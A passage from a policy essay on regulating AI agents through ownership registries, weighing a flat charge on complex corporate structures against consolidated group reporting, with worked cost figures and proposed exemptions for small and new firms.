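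Registries also take time to build and open. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states over rules on access to registers of companies' true owners, because they had missed deadlines or failed to tell the Commission what they had done. The notices came 31 years after the post-BCCI directive, and the registers cover ordinary companies, which change far more slowly than AI agents.

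### The burden on honest firms

The main objection to all these measures is that most complex structures aren't built to evade oversight. Rules that make complex structures expensive could discourage useful companies, and small firms with new ideas might find the paperwork hardest to afford. This objection is much stronger against some of the measures than others.

A flat charge on structure is a poor way to deter evasion because it can take far more from honest groups than evaders stand to gain. Suppose 200 of 10,000 complex groups are evasive, and a charge of 9 per layer would make their breaches unprofitable. If the 9,800 honest groups have ten layers each, they would pay 882,000 in total, while the evaders stood to gain only 20,000. Even if each breach did ten times as much harm as the evader gained from it, honest groups would pay more than four times the total harm. The government could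 spend that money, but some groups would abandon useful structures to avoid the charge.

Reporting on the group as a whole costs honest firms much less. If listing all the companies under one owner costs 1, the 10,000 groups would spend 10,000 in total and could keep their structures. An evader would have to give up its advantage or lie on the form. Honest firms might even benefit because, like sellers of certified derivatives, they could prove something that a dishonest rival could not. Cross-border banking grew several times over in the fifteen years after the Basel Committee called for consolidated supervision, so overseeing groups as a whole is evidently compatible with large and complicated businesses.

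New firms are a harder case because they have little time to prepare even a cheap report. Arbel and colleagues suggest that registration could begin with high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. A purchasing agent that orders office supplies would then not need a licence. Lawmakers could also exempt small businesses, as long as the size limit applied to everything one owner controls. If it applied to each company separately, all forty resin buyers might be exempt.
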